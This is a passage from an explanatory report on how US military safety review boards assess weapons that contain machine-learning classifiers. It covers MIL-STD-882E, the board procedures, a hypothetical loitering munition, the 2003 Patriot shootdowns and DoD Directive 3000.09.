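# Safety review of weapon software that contains machine learning

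## What weapon safety review is and what learned software changes

In a weapon safety review, examiners look for ways a weapon could kill, injure or destroy by accident before troops receive it. In the United States, each military department has a standing board for these reviews: the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board (WSESRB), the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board (AWSSRB) and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board (NNMSB). The boards leave judgments of a weapon's effectiveness to the program office that buys it, and judgments of its legality to military lawyers.

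Weapon safety review methods were first developed for explosives and fuzes and later extended to the computer programs inside weapons. This extension assumed that someone had written down in advance what each program should do. Some weapons now contain software that engineers have trained on examples instead. Practitioners disagree about how well the old methods suit this software.

### The carrier fires

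On 26 October 1966, a magnesium flare ignited through human error aboard the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany off Vietnam, and a panicked sailor threw it back into the flare locker instead of overboard. The fire killed 44 men, many of them pilots who breathed toxic smoke in their sleep (Cox 2017, *USS Forrestal Disaster, 29 July 1967*).

A worse accident happened nine months later on the flight deck of USS Forrestal. When the pilot of a parked F-4B fighter switched from external to internal power, several electrical malfunctions together fired a Zuni, an unguided 5-inch rocket, across the deck into other aircraft waiting to launch. The rocket ruptured a fuel tank, and at least one 1,000-pound bomb fell into the burning fuel. The fire killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

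The bombs explain much of that toll. They were AN-M65s, more than ten years old and in very poor condition, which the ship had taken aboard the day before because the newer Mark 83 was in short supply. The ship's ordnance officer thought they should be thrown overboard. The captain also considered them an extreme hazard, but he reluctantly accepted the risk because getting rid of them meant cancelling that day's mission. The firefighting team had trained with the Mark 83 and expected to have about ten minutes before a bomb exploded. The first exploded after one minute and 34 seconds and killed almost the whole team. *The USS FORRESTAL (CVA-59) fire and munition explosions*, a first-hand account, records that the Navy had no data on how long a munition could endure a fuel fire. Its data came from hot gun barrels, wood fires and a few small laboratory tests.

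Until the late 1960s, the official buying a weapon and the company making it handled its safety between them, with little formal study or testing. According to Kratovil (1998), in *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program*, the panel that investigated the Forrestal fire recommended a review board, and the Navy set one up in 1968. The board first met on 22 May that year to review the exploder of the Mark 48 torpedo. Caro (2005), in *Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D*, gives 1967 as the founding year and attributes the board to several carrier accidents. The two dates may mark the decision to create the board and its first meeting.

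The board's charter bars members from having any responsibility for the design, production or use of the weapons they review. The Forrestal's captain shows why that might matter, since he knew about the bombs but also had a mission to carry out. Over the following decades, the board's scope grew from explosives and fuzes to include fire control systems, handling equipment and embedded software. By 1998, according to Kratovil, it was formally reviewing about 55 systems a year.

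### Hazard, mishap and risk

All three boards take their vocabulary from the Department of Defense standard *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). A *mishap* is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or illness, or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a *causal factor* is whatever triggers the hazard. On the Forrestal, the hazard was a live rocket on a faulty circuit, pointing at fuelled aircraft. The electrical malfunctions were causal factors, and the launch and fire were the mishap. The hazard existed before anything went wrong, so a reviewer could in principle have found it on paper.

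*Severity* is the size of the potential harm, in four categories. In the 2012 text, Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more; Critical covers permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million; Marginal and Negligible run down from there to injuries that cost no working day. *Probability* is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, from Frequent down to Improbable, which engineers generally take to mean less than one in a million. A last level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is no longer there, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can earn it. *Risk* is the combination of severity and probability:

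| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Nearly all of a weapon's worst hazards fall in the first column, because a warhead that goes off in the wrong place can kill. Designers can sometimes reduce the severity, for instance by using a smaller charge, but mostly they move the hazard down the column by making the mishap less likely. To do that, they need some idea of how likely it is.

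### Why software has no failure rate like a bolt's

Engineers can estimate a bolt's failure rate by pulling a sample of bolts until they break, measuring how much the breaking loads vary, and comparing those loads with the load the bolt will carry in service. Records of other bolts made of the same steel also count as evidence. A safety engineer can then look up that rate in the table.

Unlike physical parts, copies of a program are identical and do not wear or crack. A software fault is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the first day and appears when a particular combination of inputs triggers it. The Department of Defense calls it "difficult at best" to estimate how often one software function will fail. It also rules out relying on past records, because developers write most software for one particular application.

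It is hard to show by testing alone that a software function almost never fails. If a function fails with probability *p* each time it runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. The test inputs must also resemble the ones the weapon will meet in use, and the count starts again whenever the code changes.

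The standard therefore has reviewers combine the severity of a possible mishap with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. The result sets how much analysis and testing the developers must do. A program that could set off a warhead with no one able to intervene gets the most scrutiny, including a review of its requirements, design and code. Confidence in the program comes from that work rather than from an estimated failure rate.

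MIL-STD-882E is the standard that contracts invoke, and it contains the mandatory definitions and tables. Two other documents explain how to do the work. The Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook (JSSSEH) of August 2010 is the US guide to software safety practice, and AOP-52 is NATO's guidance on the safety design and assessment of munition-related computing systems. *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (2012), a set of slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), traces the standard's software section to both documents.

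All three took shape before neural networks were common in weapons. Green (2023), a Navy safety engineer speaking for himself, notes in the slides *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that 882E contains no guidance on machine learning. An Air Force command drafted a successor, 882F, in January 2021 and described the existing guidance on the subject as "woefully lacking" in its cover letter. The current text is still 882E, with a Change 1 of September 2023 that GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as active. In 2024 a joint working group was still reviewing it, according to slides from an NDIA conference.

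### How engineers train a neural network

Artificial intelligence is a broader term than machine learning. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a presentation on Army aviation, distinguishes machine learning from logic- and knowledge-based systems, which draw inferences from knowledge that people have encoded. A reviewer can read a system's written rules, even when they are complicated. A *learned component* is software, typically a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

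A network that sorts pictures, for example, receives each picture as a grid of numbers and passes the numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function (commonly one that replaces a negative total with zero) and sends the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each category, such as "truck" or "car", scaled so that the scores add up to one.

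Training sets the weights. Engineers start from random values, feed in a picture that a person has labelled "truck", and read off the score *p* for "truck". A loss function turns the error into a single number. The usual choice is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. For each weight *w*, the training program calculates how a slight change would alter the loss *L*, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

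*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small constant that sets the step size. The program repeats this step over many thousands of labelled pictures. The engineers then measure the error rate on pictures they kept out of training. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "supervised learning" for this way of fitting a mapping from inputs to labels.

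882E's definition of software includes "computer data" as well as instructions. A trained network's weights are data, so the network is software and the standard's process applies to it. Reviewers run into problems when they apply that process.

Developers of safety-critical systems have traditionally written requirements first and then tested the product against them, a sequence that the National Academies call the V-model. A requirement such as "do not arm until two seconds after launch" leads to a few lines of code and a test that anyone can check against the requirement. For software that sorts pictures, the team can write "find vehicles" and name an acceptable error rate, but nobody writes down what a truck looks like at dusk, half under a tree. The labelled pictures supply that detail, so a gap in the pictures is a gap in the requirements, and there is no document in which a reviewer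 would notice it. Green's list of causal factors, which he takes from Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, includes data sets that leave out scenarios, mislabelled examples and a model optimised for the wrong objective, all of which can occur even when the code has no errors.

Reviewers also cannot read a neural network's logic. In written code, they can search for the line that issues a command and see which conditions lead to it. A network's file contains a long list of weights, often millions, and no single weight represents a concept such as "truck".

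A network can also make errors on inputs unlike its training pictures, a problem researchers call distributional shift. A network trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow. Because its scores must add up to one across its categories, it still labels an object of a kind absent from its training data, sometimes with a high score. Ordinary code also fails on inputs its authors overlooked, but they can often state the permitted range and make the program refuse the rest. Nobody knows how to state that range fully for photographs. The Forrestal's firefighters had a similar problem when they applied the ten minutes they had learned from one kind of bomb to another kind.

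Unlike most software, a classifier comes with a measured failure rate. If it mislabels 2 percent of the held-out pictures, that figure resembles a bolt's failure rate, but it holds only for pictures drawn from the same source. It is little evidence of how the classifier will perform in a place or season that the source did not cover.

The covering letter to the 882F draft described the change as the end of "the premise of deterministic software", which is slightly misleading. A trained network normally returns the same answer every time for the same picture, apart from small rounding differences on some processors. The change is that nobody can predict the answer from a specification, because there isn't one.

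### Frozen models and models that learn in service

Green also lists as a difficulty that these systems "learn and change during operation". Some do, but neural networks do not have to. Developers can stop training, fix the weights and install the same file in every weapon. Such a *frozen* model changes only when somebody trains and installs a new version, as with any other software update. Until then, weapons in the field run the same model that the board examined.

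A model that learns in service keeps adjusting its weights using data it receives after release. Two weapons from the same batch can come to behave differently from each other and from the one that was tested. Each adjustment makes the evidence gathered before release less relevant, so such a model is much harder to approve than one with fixed weights.

### A hypothetical loitering munition

A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates these differences. It is an expendable armed drone that searches an area and then dives on a target. A small crew launches it from a tube, and ordinary written code flies it. A frozen image classifier examines the camera picture, marks anything that scores as a vehicle and labels it military or civilian. A radio link carries the marked picture to an operator, who must approve an attack before the dive begins and can call it off for as long as the link holds.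 The conventional fuze contains no learned component. Its safe-and-arm function keeps the warhead from firing until the drone has launched and is clear of friendly forces.

A safety engineer has to treat these parts differently. As with the bolt, engineers can test samples of the fuze spring on a bench and measure how often it lets the fuze arm too early, while it is still next to the crew. The flight code has no such failure rate, but a reviewer can read the requirement that keeps the drone from turning back towards the launch point, find the code that implements it and check the test. The classifier has an error rate but no requirement of that kind to read. If its training pictures came from a desert and the crew launches the drone over snow, the recorded error rate no longer applies. The operator has only a few seconds to look at a marked box on a small screen and may see no sign that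 anything has changed.

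## Which US board reviews the weapon, and what it can decide

The program office buying that loitering munition has to determine early which board will review it. That depends on which services will use, carry or store the weapon, and hardly at all on whether it contains a neural network.

### Which weapons go to which board

The Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB) reviews Navy and Marine Corps weapons. It belongs to the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, an office of Naval Sea Systems Command. The board works under two series of Navy instructions, 8020.14 and 8020.6, according to *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*, a web page from the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center, which is a member of the board. The Navy reissued the policy manual in the 8020.14 series in July 2022 (U.S. Navy, 2022).

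The AWSSRB reviews Army weapons. The Army also has a separate board for fuzes, and its Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) issues its own safety documents. According to ATEC's *Safety Verification*, a web page archived in 2013, the command's test manager prepares a safety release, which clears soldiers to take part in tests, and a safety confirmation, which supports the decision to field the weapon. ATEC's commander signs both. The Department of the Army's *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023) is a major revision of the regulation behind these documents, so a program office should check older Army guidance against it.

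The Air Force and Space Force send their munitions to the NNMSB. The Department of the Air Force (2025) traces the board to a safety group formed in September 1965, four months after a disaster at Bien Hoa Air Base in Vietnam. Fourteen commands each have a vote, at least seven must attend, and the chair votes only to break a tie. The board's remit includes warheads, missiles, fuzes, racks, launchers and test equipment. It normally excludes ground-launched drones that serve only as targets, decoys or surveillance aircraft, but includes those intended to deliver munitions. The loitering munition would therefore need a review if the Air Force bought it, while an unarmed drone with the same camera and classifier might not.

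### When the boards meet together

DoD Instruction 5000.69 (2011) sets the policy on joint reviews, and the Department of Defense manual with the same number, *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), sets out the steps. A weapon needs a joint review when two or more services will use it. The manual's definition of a joint weapon also covers weapons that two or more services handle, transport or store, so an Army munition carried in a Navy ship's magazine can need a joint review even if the Navy doesn't fire it. A program manager can also request a joint review, and the lead service's board can invite the others when handling or storage raises special problems.

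A joint review replaces three hearings with one but doesn't merge the boards. It runs "in conjunction with, not in addition to" each service's own process. The chairs sit together, question the program and sign a single letter of findings. If one board has a concern specific to its service, such as storage aboard ship, the letter records it as that board's position. The NNMSB also keeps the right to deliberate separately before it settles on an Air Force view.

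One service's approval does not carry over to another unless the review was joint. The Air Force does not accept a certificate from another service or a foreign government in place of its own review, though a jointly issued certificate can satisfy it. If the Army finished the loitering munition alone and the Air Force later wanted it, the NNMSB would have to review it again. The Army office saves its successors a lot of work by identifying the likely users at the start.

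The manual is still useful for working out who reviews what, although its steps date from 2014. Its Change 2, of October 2018, only moved responsibility for the document to a different under secretary. The Air Force's 2023 instruction still relies on the manual for the NNMSB's role in joint reviews. A Joint Weapon Safety Working Group, which the Department of Defense chartered under the 2011 instruction, meets periodically to discuss problems the services share.

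The program manager's *system safety lead* prepares the case for review. A *lead coordinator* from the service in charge of buying the weapon decides whether a joint review applies, what form it will take and which specialist panels must meet first.

### The panels that examine software and fuzes

In a joint review, the program manager nominally has two hours to present to the board. That leaves no time to work through a test report, so specialist panels do that beforehand.

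The WSESRB set up its technical review panels in the late 1980s. Gabriel Soto, a Navy fuze engineer, described them in slides for a 2011 conference. The Software System Safety Technical Review Panel (SSSTRP) examines the analysis and testing of safety-critical software, firmware and software-like devices. The Fuze and Initiation Systems Technical Review Panel (FISTRP) examines fuzes, safe-and-arm devices and the initiators that start an explosion. Panel members are mostly government engineers from Navy laboratories, and people from the Army and Air Force boards may join them. His slides list fourteen members of the fuze panel, including Soto, all from Navy organizations.

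He also said that for a formal review by the fuze panel, the program sends its data 21 days ahead and spends four to six hours with the panel. The members then confer in private for two hours or more and give the program draft findings the same day. Those findings become final only when the WSESRB accepts them. For a narrow question, the program can send a letter with the relevant data. It can also ask for a technical assistance meeting about a device or a concept. These meetings produce no findings or minutes. If the software panel offers them too, they would be a good place to show reviewers a classifier before the program commits to a design.

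For joint reviews, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (JS-SSA) bring together each department's software reviewers, and a second panel, JS-FISSA, does the same for fuzes and ignition systems. Both panels take direction from the boards and report to them.

The JS-SSA does not review every weapon, because the lead coordinator decides whether it needs to meet. The manual's definition of a weapon covers its firing, launching and controlling systems, "to include safety critical software". The loitering munition's flight code clearly qualifies, since a fault could turn the drone back towards its crew. The classifier is a less clear case, because it only advises the operator, and only after the drone has left the crew behind. A program office could describe it as an operator aid with no safety function. Whether that is right depends on whether attacking the wrong target is a safety matter.

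### When each meeting falls

The US acquisition system has three main decision points. The department approves work to mature the technology at Milestone A, full engineering development at Milestone B, and the start of production at Milestone C. Between these milestones, engineers freeze part of the design at a preliminary design review and more of it at a critical design review. The manual lists all of these as possible times for a safety review, along with flight tests, shipboard tests, any event involving users, the decision on full-rate production, and any later change that affects safety.

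Only one joint review is compulsory, and it must take place before the weapon reaches the field. Earlier reviews are useful because the design can still change. At the preliminary design review, for example, reviewers could ask that the operator's approval pass through hand-written code that the classifier cannot influence. By Milestone C, the same request could mean new circuit boards and another round of tests.

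For a joint review, the safety data package is due at least 45 days before the hearing and the slides two weeks before, and the program gets draft findings on the day of the hearing. The boards can also handle simple cases by correspondence, replying within 45 days. When the NNMSB meets alone, it requires drawings and fault trees 90 days before the hearing and the finished study 45 days before, and its members normally have at least 25 days to read the material. Small drones have a faster route with a 30-day deadline.

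The software panel has to meet before all this. If the program wants a joint hearing on 1 June, its package is due by 17 April. That package should list any open findings from the JS-SSA, so the panel needs to have met in March or earlier. The panel's members also need their own data package.

### What goes in the safety data package

The boards' main evidence is the safety data package, the program's study of the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) sets the package's contents. The guide has no entry for training data and does not mention machine learning, so the right-hand column below is an inference about the loitering munition's classifier.

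| Part of the package | What the program supplies | Difficulty with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope, background | Reason for the review, earlier reviews, schedule, safety team | None in particular |
| Physical description | Production hardware, safety devices, explosives; logic diagrams for safety-critical electronics or software outside the fuze | A diagram shows where the network sits but not how it reaches an answer |
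| Functional description | The sequence from storage to target, with every safety-critical function; software function and version | The version must identify the weights as well as the code |
| Operating environments | Temperature, humidity, salt fog, dust, altitude and similar conditions | Accuracy also depends on season, terrain and the objects in view |
| Bought-in components | How the program analysed them for safety | An outside supplier may have trained the original network and kept the pictures |
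| Safety program | How the program tracks hazards and who accepts risk | None in particular |
| Safety analyses | Hazard analyses, fault trees, compliance with standards, number of hazards at each risk level | A fault tree needs a probability of error that holds in the field |
| Testing | Method, number of items, results, anomalies | The error rate holds only for pictures like those in the test |
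| Outside approvals | Up to 27 kinds, including airworthiness, bomb disposal and legal review | Mostly unaffected |

The testing entry is written for physical items. In the guide's made-up example of a good summary, testers burn two complete missiles in a fuel fire. One rocket motor bursts and stays in the pit, and the other flies straight up and lands 1,000 feet away. A board can learn something it needs to know from two missiles because missiles from the same production line are much alike and fuel fires are much the same everywhere. A report that the classifier was right on 98 percent of 2,000 pictures takes the same form, but the summary has no line for where the pictures came from.

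The Department of Defense divides much of the package into mandatory and secondary parts. Some of the entries that matter most for a classifier are secondary and therefore optional, including the description of software functions, the operating environments and the account of bought-in components. A program could fill in every mandatory part and give reviewers only one short paragraph on the classifier. The program can still attach an appendix on the training pictures, and the lead coordinator, who advises programs on what to include, is the natural person to request one from the program.

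### What a board finds, recommends and can withhold

A board issues written findings and recommendations. The program must close each finding by fixing the problem or showing that it isn't one. The Navy's public health staff describe their part on the WSESRB as making recommendations to the system commander or program executive.

The manual has a procedure for disagreements between boards and programs. The lead coordinator first tries to get the boards' members to agree, and then the program manager can ask the chairs to meet. If that fails, each chair describes the risk and recommends any limits on operations. The program manager then takes the dispute to the acquisition official with authority to accept the risk. If that official accepts the risk, the manager records any restrictions on using, handling, transporting or storing the weapon, for example aboard ships, and sends the boards a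 copy.

The manual requires the review before a weapon is fielded, but an official can still accept a risk over the boards' objection. In 1967, the Forrestal's captain accepted the old bombs at sea so that the next day's strikes could go ahead. An official who takes a comparable risk now does so in writing, after the boards have explained what could happen.

The NNMSB has more leverage in the Air Force. No new munition may enter the Air Force inventory without a certificate from the service's Chief of Safety, who can accept or reject the board's recommendation. The board withholds that recommendation until users have their technical manuals, the weapon has passed a check on its response to radio energy, and the program has closed the board's action items. Signed minutes count as interim certification, so commanders may go ahead at their own risk during the 30 days that headquarters offices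 have to comment. Offices that don't reply in that time are counted as approving. The Chief of Safety can withdraw the certificate later if a weapon's safety features prove inadequate.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Accepting a risk means signing for what is left after the designers have done what they can. The rank of the person who signs depends on the risk level, which comes from the table of severity and probability. The manual refers program offices to DoD Instruction 5000.02, in its 2015 edition, for the levels of authority:

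| Risk level | Who accepts it | User's formal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive | Required |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Required |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | Not required |

The department replaced that edition in 2020 and moved system safety into a separate engineering instruction, DoDI 5000.88, so a program office should confirm the signatories there. In a joint program each service accepts the risk for itself, so the Marine Corps could reject a hazard that the Army accepts, or accept it only with a ban on storing the munition below deck.

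If the warhead could go off near the launch crew, the severity of that hazard is Catastrophic because it could kill. If engineers rate the probability of the mishap as Occasional, the risk is High and goes to the acquisition executive. If they rate it Remote, the risk is Serious and goes to the program executive officer. If they rate it Improbable, the risk is Medium and the program manager can accept it alone. Bench tests can show which rating is right for a fuze, but nobody has a reliable figure for a hazard that depends on the classifier, so that rating is largely a judgment. Because the rating determines who can accept the risk, a program manager under pressure has a reason to favour Improbable.

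In a memorandum of 13 November 2025, the Department of the Air Force gave the NNMSB exclusive authority to assign hazard probabilities for the department's munitions themselves, regardless of the precautions others take around them. A program can still argue that a procedure, such as having an operator approve each attack, makes a mishap less likely. It cannot use that argument to lower the board's hazard probability unless the board's chair agrees in writing.

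The same memorandum created a shortcut for urgent needs. The board's chair can sign a memorandum that lists the munition's hazards and gives a rate of occurrence for each, such as a rate per use. A single rate per use suits a fuze much better than it suits a classifier. Commanders can rely on the signed memorandum for tests or temporary fielding, and the program normally has 180 days to start pursuing full certification. These rules lapse after a year, in November 2026, unless the Air Force writes them into the instruction sooner.

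### Where a program office can go wrong

Soto advised programs to start early because safety requirements can force design changes. The NNMSB holds three scheduled meetings a year, so a program that misses one must either wait about four months or pay the members' travel for an extra meeting. Any member can have a study taken off the agenda by reporting too little time to read it. A trained component can lengthen the delay. For example, if reviewers ask in May how the classifier performs over snow, the program may have to wait until winter to photograph any.

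The software panel, the JS-SSA, can easily be left out of a review. The lead coordinator can call it in based only on what the program discloses, and a package can be complete with very little about software in it. If a program office describes its classifier as a display feature, the weapon may reach the boards without any software specialist having looked at the classifier. The easiest safeguard is for the safety lead to name every learned component in the first conversation with the coordinator, including those the program considers harmless.

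Some offices may also mistake a board's finding for an acceptance of risk. The signatures in the table above are still required after a letter closes the boards' findings, and signing does not close a finding. In Soto's account of the Forrestal fire, two teams each bypassed one of the rocket's safeties, believing that the other safety would still protect the ship. A hazard could go unexamined in much the same way if a program manager thinks the board has accepted a risk while the board expects an executive to weigh it.

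Informal meetings cause similar confusion on a smaller scale. Soto noted that the fuze panel does not close findings at informal reviews, so a finding stays open even if the program leaves the meeting believing the problem is solved.

### The public record on learned components

There appears to be no public account of any of the three boards reviewing a weapon with a learned component. This is weak evidence that they haven't, because a review could happen without the public learning of it. Air Force safety studies can contain proprietary or privileged information, drafts go only to the board and a few offices, and anyone who wants to see an approved study has to ask the board's executive secretary.

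The published rules give the boards little to work with on machine learning. The NNMSB's instruction lists 33 approved standards and handbooks, including 882E and AOP-52. AOP-52 is the only one devoted to software safety, the list omits the JSSSEH, and no title refers to machine learning. The Department of Defense commits itself on its system safety web page to safe systems in fields such as autonomy and artificial intelligence, but it does not set out a procedure there. Soto remarked in 2011 that new technology often strains reviewers' ability to assess safety, but the panel's recent concerns at the time were memory chips and microcontrollers. A program office taking a trained classifier to the JS-SSA today has no published example of what an earlier program submitted or how the reviewers responded.

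## Listing the hazards: is misidentifying a target a safety matter or a legal one?

Once a program office knows which board will review its weapon, its safety engineers list the hazards. Under MIL-STD-882E, they record each one in a tracking system, along with the possible mishap, the level of risk, the planned fixes and eventually the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. If a problem is left off the list, nobody rates its risk, plans fixes or accepts the remaining risk, and the developers may do no special testing on the software that could cause it.

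Most of the hypothetical loitering munition's hazards are easy to list, such as a fuze that arms beside the crew or a fault that turns the drone back towards the launch point. It is harder to decide whether the classifier's errors belong on the list. If the classifier marks a farmer's truck as military and the operator approves the attack, the drone could dive and explode as designed, killing people whom nobody meant to kill even though nothing has broken.

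An allied army truck is an odder case. The classifier sorts vehicles only into military and civilian, so testers would score "military" as a correct answer.

### What the two reviews examine

Safety reviewers look for mishaps, which 882E defines as events that cause unintentional harm. In practice, the boards have mostly worried about people near the weapon before it reaches its target, such as the crew that launches it or the sailors who sleep above the magazine.

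Military lawyers review whether US forces can lawfully use the weapon at all. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, they check whether a treaty or other rule bans it, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that no one could use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Few weapons fail that last test. A munition that often misidentified tractors as armoured vehicles might still pass, because a crew could use it lawfully over empty desert. A commander separately judges whether a particular attack is lawful at the time, often with a legal adviser.

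The lawyers can attach limits to a weapon, but they are not engineers and may have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. A safety board can therefore leave misidentification to the lawyers, who leave it to commanders, without anyone outside the program asking how often the weapon picks the wrong object.

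### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

This happened with Patriot, a ground-based system with no learned component that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies each one from details such as speed and flight path, using rules that engineers wrote.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification transponder did not reply to the battery's query, probably because of a power failure on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them, and fired in self-defence.

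The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the crew needed rules only for those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

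On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, nearly everything in the sky was friendly, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles.

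A lawyer would have had no reason to object to Patriot, which is a lawful weapon. A safety engineer who looked only for malfunctions might also have approved it, since the computer applied its rules as written. But an engineer who had listed "fires on a friendly aircraft" as a hazard would have had to ask what could cause it, and overly broad rules and a transponder that does not reply are natural answers. No design review could have prevented another contributing factor, a commander's decision to operate the battery before its communications equipment arrived.

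### How Directive 3000.09 treats unintended engagements

US policy calls events like both shootdowns *unintended engagements*. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued an earlier version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

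An engagement can meet this definition even if nothing breaks. The Patriot crew's did, because they meant to hit a missile and hit a Tornado. The farmer's truck and the allied truck also fit. The directive's definition of *failure* is just as broad, and includes human error, confusing displays, jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. Programs must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", for which the directive sets no number, while still meeting the mission.

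Pentagon policy requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The design must also let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 US statement at the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances.

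Some weapons also need a *senior review*. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Officials must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and that lawyers have finished a preliminary review by the first stage and a complete one by the second. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review.

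The requirement applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and some of those are exempt. The loitering munition is *semi-autonomous* because an operator chooses each target. It remains semi-autonomous if its classifier finds, tracks and prioritises candidates, provided the operator makes the final decision. The program must document that it qualifies for the exemption, after which no senior official has to review it.

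If engineers made a small design change so that the drone, after losing its radio link, attacked whatever the classifier marked as military, the weapon would need a senior review. An operator can select a "specific target group" in advance, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets doesn't count as one. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm sets off after a particular formation and the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether drones that go looking for the individual tanks are still attacking the group the operator selected.

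Patriot would probably be exempt from the senior review when it defends a base against missiles, because the directive exempts supervised systems that engage materiel targets to protect installations or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks. The best-known American case of automated misidentification therefore involved a type of weapon that mostly doesn't need the senior review. Such weapons still have to go through testing, legal review and system safety work, and the safety board's hazard list matters more for them because they usually skip the senior review.

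There is little public evidence of how the senior review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a broader survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so this may be less alarming than it looks, but the directive requires programs to provide for monitoring that would show when a changed design or environment calls for new tests.

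### Whether the ordered update has appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have the directive reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026, section 3(a)).

On 13 August the official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still carried the version of 25 January 2023 with no changes. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version since then, but it may have issued one without an announcement. It revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. For now a program office should work to the 2023 text and check the official list before each review.

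The order gives little indication of how an update would affect the definition of an unintended engagement. But it calls for "robust" AI, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. For the munition's classifier, that could mean showing how it performs over snow even if the program planned to use it only in the desert.

Outside analysts want the update to go further. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the classifier ran on a computer at a command post, a program office could more easily claim that it wasn't part of the munition and so avoid the safety board's review. The proposal would make that claim harder to defend.

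### What Change 1 added to 882E

In August 2022 the Secretary of Defense approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which was meant to reduce the number of civilians US forces kill and injure. Action 4.k called for updating 882E so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that help protect civilians, such as the ability to make a weapon safe after it fails to explode, call it off after launch, or adjust the size of its blast.

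The result was Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, three days before the plan's deadline. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, sets out the additions:

- The foreword now lists mitigating the risk of civilian harm among the department's commitments, beside protecting personnel from accidents. It also names civilian harm planners among the people who should use the standard.
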